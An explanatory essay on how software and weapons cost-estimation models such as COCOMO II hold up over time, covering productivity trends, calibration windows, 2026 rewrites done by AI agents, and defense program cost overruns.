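Chen and colleagues assert, without offering evidence, that constants from one decade are unlikely to suit the next decade's projects. Menzies and colleagues, whose comparison included projects that ended as late as 2010, concluded that COCOMO II's constants from 2000 were not out of date. Their evidence is modest, since the latest group had only 17 projects.

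One reason the constants could last is that the ratings absorbed much of the change. Nguyen, Huang and Boehm (2010), in *An Analysis of Trends in Productivity and Cost Drivers over Years*, examined 341 projects from 1970 to 2009. Productivity rose over the period, and 13 of COCOMO II's 22 cost drivers (the 17 multipliers and 5 scale factors) trended with the year of completion. To connect the two, they used a measure they called difficulty, which combines the ratings into one number. Dividing the COCOMO II equation by size shows how such a number works:

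effort / Size = A × D, where D = Size^(E−1) × EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EM₁₇

Productivity is 1/(A × D), where D is the difficulty. It can rise because D falls, as teams get better tools or more mature processes, or because A falls, meaning that projects with identical ratings now take less work. Only a fall in A makes the calibration obsolete.

With every rating nominal, the 100 KSLOC project has a D of 1.58, and the team produces about 215 lines per person-month. If better tools raise the tools rating from nominal to high, its multiplier drops from 1.00 to 0.90, D falls to 1.42, and output rises to about 239 lines. A chart of lines per person-month by year would show a trend, but the formula would be as accurate as before. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis implies that much of the drift since 1970 came from changes in variables the model already included.

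This helps in estimating a project whose team and tools are known. It helps less with a ten-year forecast, which also requires predicting the ratings of future projects. The meaning of a rating can also change over time. Boehm's group changed both the multipliers and the scale for tool use between the 1981 model and its successor, so a "high" rating from 1980 and one from 2000 may describe quite different tools. If the scale were never updated, every project would eventually score at the top, and any further gains would appear as a fall in A.

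### How fast productivity rose

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, by Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, analyzes a second long record, a later release of the Finnish database that Briand's team had used. It holds 602 projects from 1978 to 2003, with sizes in function points, recounted under the same rules throughout. Projects up to 1994 delivered an average of 0.177 function points per hour, and projects from 1997 on delivered 0.233, about a third more. That is an increase of perhaps 2% or 3% a year, depending on where one puts the middle of the earlier period.

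The path was uneven. Premraj and colleagues estimated a separate effort rate for each year, with adjustments for business sector and type of project. Productivity improved until the early 1990s, worsened until about 1997, then improved again more gently. The years before the late 1980s have so few projects that their figures are shaky. The average also conceals large differences between sectors, as the mean function points per hour show:

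| Sector | Projects up to 1994 | Projects from 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.116 | 0.237 | +104% |
| Insurance | 0.116 | 0.191 | +65% |
| Public administration | 0.232 | 0.270 | +16% |
| Retail | 0.253 | 0.279 | +10% |
| Manufacturing | 0.34 | 0.34 | none |

A bank that kept its old rate would have overestimated its later projects by a factor of two, while a manufacturer's old rate would have stayed about right. Applying the average gain of a third would have given both poor estimates. The company that runs the database suggested that the banks were benefiting from heavy investment in new system architectures during the 1990s.

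Overall, the year accounted for 8% of the variation in productivity over a quarter of a century, and the company accounted for 26%. Nearly every company worked in only one sector, so the company's 26% includes much of the variation between sectors.

The kind of project also changed. Maintenance projects first appear in the data in 1997, and their effort grows much more slowly with size, with a fitted exponent of 0.73 against 0.98 for new development. At 100 function points, both equations give about 600 hours. At 1,000, they give roughly 3,300 hours for maintenance and 5,800 for new development. An estimator who had only the older data would have been about right on small maintenance jobs but would have increasingly overestimated larger ones.

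Reifer (2017) reports similar growth rates in *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century*, which compares benchmarks from 2000 with 1,000 projects in his 2010 database. Productivity rose 31.8% over the decade on commercial projects and 17.1% on defense projects, or 2.8% and 1.6% a year. Reifer says the pace did not depend on which new method was in fashion. Outsiders cannot check this because he collects the data under confidentiality agreements, and he advises readers to compare his figures with their own.

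He acknowledges that such numbers change easily. Counting comments and blank lines can add 20% to 40% to a program's size. Leaving the requirements and early design work out of the effort raises measured productivity by 40% to 60%. In one class of telecommunications software, shipping with several times the usual number of defects raises measured productivity by 18% to 40%. Any of these effects could match or exceed a decade of real progress. The survey *Understanding Software Productivity* finds that different ways of measuring productivity can even show opposite trends.

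TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015) reports the opposite trend in the database of QSM, the firm behind the SLIM model, where productivity has fallen over time, along with project size and effort. The average project took about two years in the early 1980s and ten to eleven months from 1995 on. If small projects in that database are less productive than large ones, the fall in productivity may reflect smaller projects more than worse work. Projects in the Finnish data also became smaller, but their effort was nearly proportional to their size, so the change in size would hardly affect measured productivity.

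### Recent projects or more projects

If the effort needed for a given job falls by a few percent a year, data from old projects gradually becomes misleading. A moving window drops the old data by fitting the model only to recently finished projects, such as the last 30 or those from the last three years, and refitting it as new projects finish. Barbara Kitchenham and colleagues proposed a window of 30 projects in 2002, after finding that their regression changed from one period to the next.

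A shorter window makes the fit less precise because it contains fewer projects. In an invented example, a company finishes 10 projects a year, the effort for a given job falls by 3% a year, and the scatter around the line is 0.5 in natural logarithms. The company calibrates only the constant A. With a window of w years, the average project is w/2 years old, so A is too high by about 0.015 × w in logarithms. Random scatter adds an error of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of projects. The total error is the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares.

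| Window | Projects | Error in A from old data | Error in A from few data | Combined error in A | Typical error on the next project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.525 |
| 4 years | 40 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.099 | 0.510 |
| 10 years | 100 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.158 | 0.524 |
| 20 years | 200 | 0.300 | 0.035 | 0.302 | 0.584 |

The best window is just under four years. One year of data is about as bad as ten, for opposite reasons. The forecast error in the last column changes little, because the ordinary scatter between projects is much larger than the error in A. Using four years of data instead of ten improves the forecast by only 3%, and using four instead of twenty improves it by 13%. The window matters far more when effort changes faster. If effort fell by 10% a year, the best window would be under two years, and a company that used ten years of data would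 have a typical error of 0.71 instead of 0.52.

Tests on real projects gave similar results. In 2009 Lokan and Mendes tested windows on 228 projects that one organization had completed between 1994 and 2003, as it moved from mostly new systems to mostly enhancements. Windows of up to 23 projects did worse than using the whole history. Windows of 85 or more cut the mean relative error by about 15%, but did not significantly reduce the average error in hours. In a second study, which defined windows by time, three to four years worked best, cutting the mean relative error by about 7% (for example, from 50% to 46.5%) and the average error in hours by about 4%. Real models need more projects than the example's 40 because they fit several constants. *Investigating the Significance of the Bellwether Effect to Improve Software Effort Prediction* (2021) likewise found that windows of about three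 years did best, provided they held at least 75 projects.

According to *Analyzing the Stationarity Process in Software Effort Estimation Datasets* (2021), neither windows of fixed length nor windows with a fixed number of projects improved estimates in the Finnish data, and Lokan and Mendes advised companies not to throw away their older projects. Sousuke Amasaki and Lokan later improved estimates on the same data by using windows of 80 or more projects and giving more weight to recent ones. These results conflict, which is less surprising because Finnish productivity rose slowly and unevenly. When the trend is weak, the expected gain is so small that details of the method can determine whether a study finds one. For COCOMO, Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibrating on recently completed projects gave better estimates than calibrating on all of them.

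An analyst could instead keep every project and add the date to the formula as a variable. When Masateru Tsunoda and colleagues compared six ways of using dates in 2013, none was best on two of their three datasets. A date term also assumes that the trend will continue. A trend line fitted to the Finnish projects of the 1980s would have predicted further productivity gains in the mid-1990s, when productivity was falling.

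## Software written by AI agents as a test of the cost models

Fitting a cost model to recent projects helps when the effort for a given job changes by a few percent a year. During 2026, engineers gave entire software rewrites to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write, run and correct code with little supervision. On some of these jobs, the effort fell by far more than a few percent. Engineers have published the costs of two of the rewrites, so anyone can run COCOMO II on the same jobs with its constants from 2000.

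### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's bugs. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects most such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun to Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026, with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writing the code.

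Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each kind of Zig code into Rust. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and for every copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for errors in it. Their commits on May 4 added about 796,000 lines. None of the code worked when the first draft was complete. Most of the remaining time went into fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

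The Zig program had 535,496 lines without comments. With every rating nominal, COCOMO II gives this estimate for writing that much new code:

2.94 × 535.5^1.0997 ≈ 2,945 person-months

The model's schedule equation turns this into about 47 months for an average team of 63. Other reasonable settings change the effort estimate a good deal. The manual's worked example uses an exponent of 1.15 for an average large project, which would give about 4,040 person-months, while the best possible scale factors would give 894. Sumner supervised the work for 11 days, which is at most 1.7 person-months, counting all 24 hours of each day.

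### New code or translation?

The estimate of 2,945 person-months is for a different job from the one Claude did, because it includes designing the program and working out how to test it, which Bun's developers had been doing since 2021. Sumner wanted as few changes in behavior as possible, and told Claude to produce Rust that looked like a direct conversion of the Zig.

COCOMO II's reuse formula fits the job better. A port leaves the design alone but changes every line, and testing it may take as much work as testing a new program. With those percentages, and a team that knows the old code completely, the formula counts each old line as 0.6 of a new one, and the estimate is still about 1,680 person-months. The separate rate that the USC Center for Software Engineering set for automatically translated code, 2,400 statements per person-month, gives a much lower figure:

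535,496 / 2,400 ≈ 223 person-months

This is the fairer comparison, but the rate comes from a single COBOL system, in which tools translated 13,131 statements. Bun is about 40 times as large. The share of the COBOL system's code that the tools could translate also varied with the target, from 96% for a batch program to 50% for an interactive one. If people had to write just 10% of Bun as new code, the estimate would nearly double, to about 435 person-months. Converting Zig to Rust is also harder than the word "translation" suggests. Rust requires information about how long each piece of memory stays in use, and Zig code doesn't record this, so Claude had to work it out for every field of every data structure.

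Sumner himself guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 36 person-months. They would have had to port nearly 15,000 lines per person-month by hand, six times the rate the manual gives for automatic tools. Experts usually guess too low, and he may have too. But he had ported a large program between languages by hand before, and engineers who know a codebase well are much faster than the nominal team in COCOMO. A low guess also makes the AI look less impressive, so his employer's interests don't explain it.

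### What the agents cost

Claude's work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Assuming a round $20,000 for a person-month of engineering, that equals about eight person-months, and Sumner's own time brings the total to about nine. A comparison with person-months that left out the computing would make the job look roughly ten times cheaper than it was.

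The effort saved depends almost entirely on the baseline. Nine person-months is about a quarter of Sumner's estimate for the work by hand, a twenty-fifth of the estimate for translation, and less than a three-hundredth of the estimate for new code.

The total also doesn't cover all the work needed for a finished product. COCOMO counts effort until a system is ready for use, whereas Sumner's 11 days ended when he merged the code into the main version, before he was confident enough to release it. The team then went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. One came from a placeholder that Claude had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. But the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

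### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub, the code-hosting company, ported the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, did most of the work himself using Copilot. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. He merged the work in 128 pull requests (proposed code changes) over about 14.5 weeks while colleagues kept adding features, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). By his accounting, reported in the newsletter Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), the AI cost about $120,000 and the port took roughly three weeks of his own time. Toub thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

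| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size entered in the formulas | 535,496 lines of Zig | 800,000 lines of Rust |
| COCOMO II, as new code | 2,945 person-months | 4,580 person-months |
| COCOMO II, as translated code | 223 person-months | 333 person-months |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | 3 engineers for about a year | a whole team for a year or two |
| Lead engineer's time | 11 days | about 3 weeks |
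| AI bill | $165,000 | $120,000 |

The estimate of 333 person-months is rough because the manual's rate applies to lines in the old program, and 800,000 is the number of lines in the new one. If Toub had a team of ten in mind, his estimate is 120 to 240 person-months, much closer to the translation estimate than to the estimate for new code.

Three weeks understates the human labor. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new runtime, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. COCOMO's data come from projects where people wrote every line, so reading the code was never a large separate task that a company could decide to skip.

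Both accounts come from companies that sell AI coding tools. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude that outsiders couldn't yet buy. GitHub sells Copilot. A company that spent $150,000 on an agent-written port that never worked would have little reason to write about it, so the published cases probably overstate the typical result.

They are also ports, which suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex explains that agents can check a port against the old program, which serves as the specification, while the right result for a new program is often unclear. Bun's tests were especially good for this because they are in TypeScript and so didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Other rewrites in 2026 were less dramatic. A core team of six at Shopify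 rebuilt the company's Shop app in 12 weeks, which is about 19 person-months.

### Output across many developers

Studies that follow many developers avoid this selection and find far smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Turnover doesn't explain the rise, since the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more, by a factor of 2.15.

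The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose much faster, from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request grew about twelvefold, to roughly $19. At the same $20,000 per person-month, the cost of a pull request fell from about $940 of labor to about $470 of labor and AI together. AI made up about 4% of the $470, compared with about 90% of the cost of the Bun port.

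A pull request isn't a fixed amount of work, however. The order was to double the number of merged pull requests, so developers had a reason to split their changes into smaller ones. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which suggests the extra changes weren't junk but doesn't rule out that they were smaller.

The number of finished products is harder to inflate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study is the subject of MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. Simple arithmetic can account for most of that gap. Suppose coding takes a share s of the labor in a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before:

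labor per release = (1 − s) + s / 2.8

For the same people to make 30% more releases, labor per release has to fall to 1/1.3, or about 0.77, of its old level. That happens when s, the share of labor spent on coding, is about 0.36. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because design, review, testing and meetings would still take 64% of the old labor.

The other work may also change. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events from 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully reach software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

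Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews in 103 code repositories became faster and less detailed after developers adopted agents. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. The 669 developers who adopted agents kept up their coding effort and wrote somewhat more tests. The two studies reached different results on review time. The comparison across firms is more useful for estimating costs because it also tracks what the firms produced.

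In COCOMO's terms, 30% more releases from the same staff is an effort multiplier of 0.77, close to the model's existing multiplier of 0.81 for a team with very high experience of the application. The Bun port would need a multiplier of about 0.04 on the translation estimate. One new value of A could correct the model only if the multiplier were about the same for every kind of project, and these two differ by a factor of nearly 20. The two big ports also provide little evidence about the slope, or how effort grows with size, because both produced around 800,000 lines.

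### When lines of code become cheap

Lines of code were a useful measure of size because people had to write each one and make it work, so labor rose with the number of lines. An agent can produce 796,000 lines in a day, and the line count is then a poor guide to the remaining work, which depends more on how well people specified the program and how easily they can test it.

The line count also becomes less stable. Bun has about 535,000 lines in Zig and about 780,000 in Rust. Entering the Rust figure raises COCOMO's estimate for new code from 2,945 to about 4,450 person-months, although users get the same functions. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, coding activity per release may have more than doubled, since activity grew 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold. An estimator who entered the extra lines into a formula from 2000 would conclude that releases had become much more expensive.

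Long before AI agents, the COCOMO II manual had a rule for programs that write code. It counts the instructions people give to a code generator, not the generator's output, because size should reflect intellectual work. For Bun, that would mean counting the porting guide and the prompts. If those came to 2,000 lines, an invented figure, the estimate would be about six person-months, which is at least close to the actual cost. But an estimator can't know the length of the prompts in advance. An older model would also have produced much less from the same prompts, so the formula would need some measure of the model's capability.

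Function points avoid the problem of padded code and suit new software. They don't help with a port, because the program does the same things before and after.

The unit of effort is changing too. COCOMO predicts person-months, but an agent's work is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The Bun port used 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion new input tokens and 72 billion input tokens that the system had already stored. Airframe estimators dealt with changing wages by predicting hours and multiplying by the current rate, and software estimators could likewise predict tokens and multiply by the current price. But an hour of riveting was much the same amount of work in 1960 as in 1970, whereas a newer model may need far fewer tokens for the same job, or may use more to do it better.

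### An AI factor for COCOMO

Estimators began adjusting their models before these rewrites. In *Systems Acquisition Cost Modeling Initiative for AI Assistance*, Madachy, Bell and Longshore (2024) propose adding a cost driver called "AI Assistance Usage" to COCOMO. Ray Madachy, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, co-wrote the COCOMO II book. The driver has five ratings, from very low, where a team hardly uses AI, to very high, where the whole process is designed to get the most from it. A nominal rating means the team regularly uses AI for some tasks, but AI isn't central to the work.

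That choice of nominal affects the rest of the model. The constant A, 2.94, comes from projects before 2000, which used no such AI and would now rate very low instead of nominal. If the multiplier for very low were 1.25, the model would overestimate those projects by 25% unless A fell to about 2.35. Madachy and colleagues therefore expect the model's overall coefficients to change, along with the drivers for reliability, experience and capability.

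To find the multipliers, Madachy's team planned to divide each project's actual effort by what COCOMO predicts without the new driver. A project that took 60 person-months against a prediction of 100 has an "ideal" multiplier of 0.6, and a regression across many such projects gives a value for each rating. The team also planned a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In 2024 the team had a survey form, a rating scale and a method, but no multipliers from either the experts or the data.

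The numbers in *Systems and Software Engineering Cost Modeling for AI Assistance* (Madachy, Longshore and Bell, 2024) come from small trials. ChatGPT helped write a program for COSYSMO, a cost model for systems engineering, in 65 minutes instead of an estimated eight hours. A mapping application took an hour and a quarter instead of an estimated six and a quarter. For changes to models of a vehicle's design, the time saved was negligible on simple changes and perhaps 50% to 75% on harder ones. In each case the time without AI is a guess, and tasks this short are weak evidence about a project of several years.

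Like the Bun port, the COSYSMO program was built from material prepared in advance. The researchers gave ChatGPT the formula, the table of multipliers and a set of tests. Without that preparation, ChatGPT had earlier failed to build COCOMO II, a similar program, and had produced no saving. A driver that rates only how much a team uses AI would give both attempts the same score.

Madachy and colleagues concluded that lines of generated code were becoming less useful for judging effort, and proposed "query points", an adaptation of function points that measures the size and complexity of what an AI produces. They also planned a version of the AI factor for COSYSMO. They saw clear early evidence that AI assistants did not scale to larger tasks. Two years later, agents were rewriting programs of half a million lines, so a slope fitted to the 2024 trials would no longer have held.

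Rapid change limits how well any calibration can work, even with a good driver and a good measure of size. Suppose the effort for a given job halves every year at the invented company that finishes 10 projects a year. That is roughly the pace at which pull requests doubled in the study by He and colleagues. The best window for calibrating A is then a little under six months, which would hold about five projects, the fewest the COCOMO II manual recommends.

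## Records of defense cost estimates against final costs

Kemerer tested the software models with the actual sizes of finished programs, but officials who approve a new weapon have only an early cost estimate for equipment that nobody has fully designed. Comparing such estimates with later costs measures the whole error, including the error in guessing what contractors will build.

### Twenty-two weapons of the 1950s

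In the late 1950s, Eugene Brussell of RAND collected cost estimates for 22 major items of Air Force equipment: nine fighters, three bombers, four cargo and tanker aircraft, and six missiles. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) used his figures to calculate a factor for each item by dividing the latest available estimate of average production cost per unit, excluding development, by the earliest.

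The raw factors range from 1.0 to 57.6 and average 6.5, but they overstate the estimators' errors. Prices rose by an average of 28% between the two dates. The military also usually bought fewer units than planned, and shorter production runs cost more per unit. On an 80% learning curve, cutting an order from 1,000 units to 250 raises the average unit cost by 56%, even if everything else goes to plan.

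Brussell and his colleague Robert Summers each adjusted the factors for prices and quantity, using the same data but their own judgment. The table gives the mean factors from both.

| Equipment | Items | Unadjusted | Adjusted by Brussell | Adjusted by Summers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
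| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The adjustments, mainly the one for quantity, cut the average factor by half or more. Marshall and Meckling describe the remaining increase as 240% to 300%, but factors of 2.4 and 3.2 are increases of 140% and 220%. A few very large overruns also raise the average. The median factor is about 1.5 in both adjusted sets, so a typical item cost about 50% more than its first estimate.

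The data are rough. Some of the first estimates date from later in development than others, and some of the latest figures are still estimates because the program was unfinished or had been canceled. For one missile, Brussell's adjusted factor is 14.7 and Summers's is 6.4. Marshall and Meckling argue that such defects would matter if the estimates were off by around 25%, but not when the errors are this large.

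Marshall and Meckling attribute the differences between classes to the amount of new technology. A cargo plane typically used engines already in service and often a modified version of an existing airframe, while the missiles needed guidance computers and engines with little precedent. They asked technical experts to rate how large an advance each program sought. In the two adjusted sets, the six programs with small advances had mean factors of 1.3 and 1.4, the six with medium advances 1.8 and 1.7, and the ten with large advances 5.0 and 3.4.

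Three of those ten have factors close to 1, but their first available estimates were made fairly late in development. Excluding these three raises the averages for large advances to 6.7 and 4.4. However, the experts probably knew how some of the programs had turned out, which may make the pattern look stronger than it is.

### Mispriced designs and changed designs

An early estimate can be wrong because the estimator misprices the planned design or because contractors end up building a different one. Marshall and Meckling believed that, for most major equipment, errors from mispricing are small compared with errors of the second kind. Their examples of the second kind include a guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds but weighed a ton, and a development plan for 15 test articles that ended up needing 45. In cost-model terms, a changed design is an input error, and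 mispricing a fixed design is a formula error.

A fitted formula can separate error in the weight estimate from error in the formula. Suppose an estimator predicts labor hours for an airframe expected to weigh 20,000 pounds, but it weighs 30,000 pounds and takes 66% more hours than predicted. With a weight exponent of 0.8, the extra weight accounts for a 38% increase. Rerunning the formula with the actual weight leaves the actual hours about 20% above the prediction (1.66/1.38), and that error comes from the formula.

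Marshall and Meckling could not separate pricing errors from the effects of design changes for their 22 items, because the original designs were never produced and nobody knew what they would have cost. They therefore present their claim about design changes as a belief. The best evidence for it is the cargo and tanker aircraft, whose designs changed little. Their errors averaged about 20% and probably came almost entirely from pricing. Missile designs changed a great deal, and their errors were several times as large. But missiles also contained parts that nobody had priced before, so larger pricing errors could also explain the difference.

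COCOMO made large overestimates in Kemerer's test even when given the true project sizes, which is a reason not to extend the claim too far. A formula can fail on an unfamiliar kind of project even with perfect inputs. Weapon estimators typically priced a planned design component by component, a method that may do well when the design is fixed and its parts are familiar.

When a cost estimate proves too low, Marshall and Meckling don't accept the excuse that it was for a different weapon. The people deciding whether to develop a missile want to know what a given range and payload will cost by a given date, and they use the estimate as if it answered that question.

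### Formulas for the overrun itself

If overruns follow a pattern, analysts can fit a formula to them too. Summers (1965), in *Cost estimates as predictors of actual weapon costs*, used 68 estimates that were made at various stages of the 22 programs. Harman and Henrichsen (1970), in *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction*, reprint his equation:

F = 11.9 × e^(0.097t − 0.032tA − 0.311A + 0.015A² + 0.008L − 0.075(T − 1940))

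F is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, and t is the share of the development period that had passed at the time of the estimate. A is the technical advance, which RAND engineers rated at between 5 and 16 for these programs. L is the length of development in months, and T is the calendar year. For a program with an A of 12.2, the average for the 1950s, F is about a quarter lower for an estimate made at the end of development than for one made at the start. Oddly, F falls as A rises, until A reaches about 11.

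The last term is a time trend, which Summers added to represent estimators' growing skill. It lowers the factor by about 7% a year. For a five-year program with an A of 12.2 and an estimate made at the start of development, the equation gives a factor of 1.9 in 1950 and 0.6 in 1965. The 1965 factor means that the weapon should cost nearly 40% less than the estimate, but according to Harman and Henrichsen's formulas, typical aircraft and missile programs of the 1960s cost 20% to 27% more than their estimates.

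Harman and Henrichsen left out the date. One of their formulas, fitted to 55 estimates from the 1950s, is

F = 0.917 × e^(0.00087 × M × A)

where M is the number of months from the estimate to the first delivery. For an average program of the 1950s, with an M of 42.8 and an A of 12.2, it gives 1.44. Programs of the 1960s were shorter and less ambitious, with averages of 37.8 and 8.9, and for these the formula gives 1.23. The same kind of formula fitted to 21 estimates from the 1960s gives 1.27.

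The formula from the 1950s still predicted well a decade later, while the time trend predicted badly. Average overruns had shrunk mainly because the programs had changed, and the formula included the relevant features as inputs. The test was somewhat easier than a real forecast because M is the actual time to delivery, which nobody knows in advance. The formula from the 1960s did much worse on the programs of the 1950s, probably because the less ambitious programs of the 1960s contained little information about very ambitious ones.

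In 1969 RAND researchers reported that cost estimates in the 1960s were about 25% less optimistic than those of the 1950s. The evidence of improvement disappeared after Harman and Henrichsen corrected some errors in the data and added newer cost figures for the C-5A transport and the F-111 fighter, which were both still in production.

### The Pentagon's reports to Congress

Later studies rely mostly on Selected Acquisition Reports, which the Pentagon sends to Congress on its largest programs. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) defines cost growth as the ratio of the estimate in a program's final report to a baseline from an earlier milestone. A common baseline is Milestone B, the approval for development. Many of the first estimates in Brussell's data were made before that approval, so the smaller growth in these reports doesn't prove that estimators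 got better.

*Surveying Cost Growth* (Sipple, White and Greiner, 2004) summarizes several of these studies. A 1993 RAND study found average cost growth of about 20%, excluding inflation and changes in quantity, which had the largest effect on costs. In 2000, researchers at the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization found that development costs grew 21% and production costs 19%, and that only 7% to 16% of programs finished at or below their target.

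In 2001 a team at the Naval Air Systems Command grouped 318 cases by which baselines each program had. Development costs grew by an average of 30% in programs with an early planning baseline and 25% in those without one. The early phase exists to reduce risk, so risky programs are the most likely to go through it. An earlier baseline also leaves more time for costs to grow.

RAND reported a much higher average in 2006, finding that costs grew by 46% from Milestone B in programs completed over the previous 30 years, according to a RAND research brief on the DefenceTalk website. RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* calls this higher than previously thought. Part of the difference from the 1993 figure probably comes from counting only finished programs, since an average that includes young programs understates final growth. The 1993 study had found that growth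 builds up by about 2.2 percentage points a year, which implies about 11% growth five years past a program's baseline and about 33% after fifteen years.

The evidence on whether cost growth has improved over time is mixed but mostly negative. According to the RAND brief, development cost growth stayed high for three decades without significant improvement. The Naval Air Systems Command team concluded that cost growth had declined after 1986, the last year of the Reagan arms buildup, but only two of its five comparisons were statistically significant.

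The studies also differ on whether small programs have more cost growth. Small programs had more growth on average in the RAND and missile defense studies, and the RAND researchers suggested that managers scrutinize large programs more closely. The Navy team found no statistically significant difference, but it did find more extreme overruns among small programs, perhaps because officials cancel a large program in trouble sooner than a small one.

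### Overruns in 2025 and 2026

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress and reviews major weapons programs every year. In 2025 it found that the combined cost estimates for 30 major programs had risen by $49.3 billion since its previous review. It attributed the rise partly to inflation and development delays.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programs. The average time for a major program to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise further. Several programs have postponed intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates. Using the latest official estimates to measure growth in unfinished programs will therefore understate it.

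Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III. In July 2024 the Pentagon put its cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than when it approved development in 2020. The increase triggered a review under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which applies when a program's unit cost rises too much. During the review, the program lost its Milestone B approval, as Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*.

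Much of the Sentinel program is construction. The change from Minuteman to Sentinel means replacing more than 600 facilities in five states, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026). The plans for these facilities are still changing. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) describes a revised approach that may require the Air Force to buy land.

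Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were not ready in September 2026, when Air Force leaders outlined further design changes. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the Pentagon was close to approving development again. The 2020 estimate was for a plan the Air Force will not carry out, so it may never be clear how much of the 81% cost increase came from underestimating that plan's cost and how much from changing the plan.

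### Why estimates come in low

Marshall and Meckling thought estimates were optimistic because contractors want contracts and the services want money from the Pentagon and Congress. Most military development contracts were cost-plus, meaning the government paid the actual cost of the work plus a fee, so a contractor lost little by bidding low. The errors were mostly underestimates, which fits this explanation, since uncertainty alone should produce about as many overestimates as underestimates.

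Even honest estimators could underestimate costs. Summers pointed out that a development program starts with the cheapest configuration that might meet its goals. When that fails, the engineers try a more expensive one. An estimate based on the first configuration will therefore usually be too low.

Incentives also don't easily explain why the Air Force's missiles had factors of 4 to 6 while its cargo aircraft had 1.2. Marshall and Meckling suggest one possible explanation based on incentives. The Air Force could buy a commercial substitute for some cargo aircraft, so the contractor would have lost the sale if there had been a large overrun. One study in Sipple and colleagues' survey found no significant difference in cost growth between competitive and non-competitive programs, though costs should have grown more in competitive programs if companies bid low mainly to beat their rivals.

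The effect of changed requirements on cost is harder to isolate. The services sometimes ask for more, for example because an enemy's defenses have improved. They may also keep a requirement that turns out to be difficult. Marshall and Meckling found that performance usually fell only slightly short of what the services had asked for, while the ten weapons that had usable dates arrived an average of two years late. The military had mostly kept its requirements and accepted delays and higher costs.

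The Pentagon's reports sort cost changes into seven categories, including engineering, estimating and schedule. These categories are of limited use because a heavier guidance system could count as an engineering change or as a bad estimate. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) says that the Pentagon's budget process commits money to weapons before anyone knows what the military needs, which makes later changes likely.

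The link between cost growth and new technology has the best statistical support, since cost growth factors rise with the rated technological advance in both Marshall and Meckling's data and Harman and Henrichsen's formulas. The 1993 RAND study found that programs with prototypes had more cost growth than others, most likely because the riskiest programs build the most prototypes. The finding therefore doesn't show that testing technology early fails to save money. GAO still sees immature technology as a cause of delay, and 18 of 40 programs that entered a rapid development track between 2018 and 2025 did so with technologies that were not ready.

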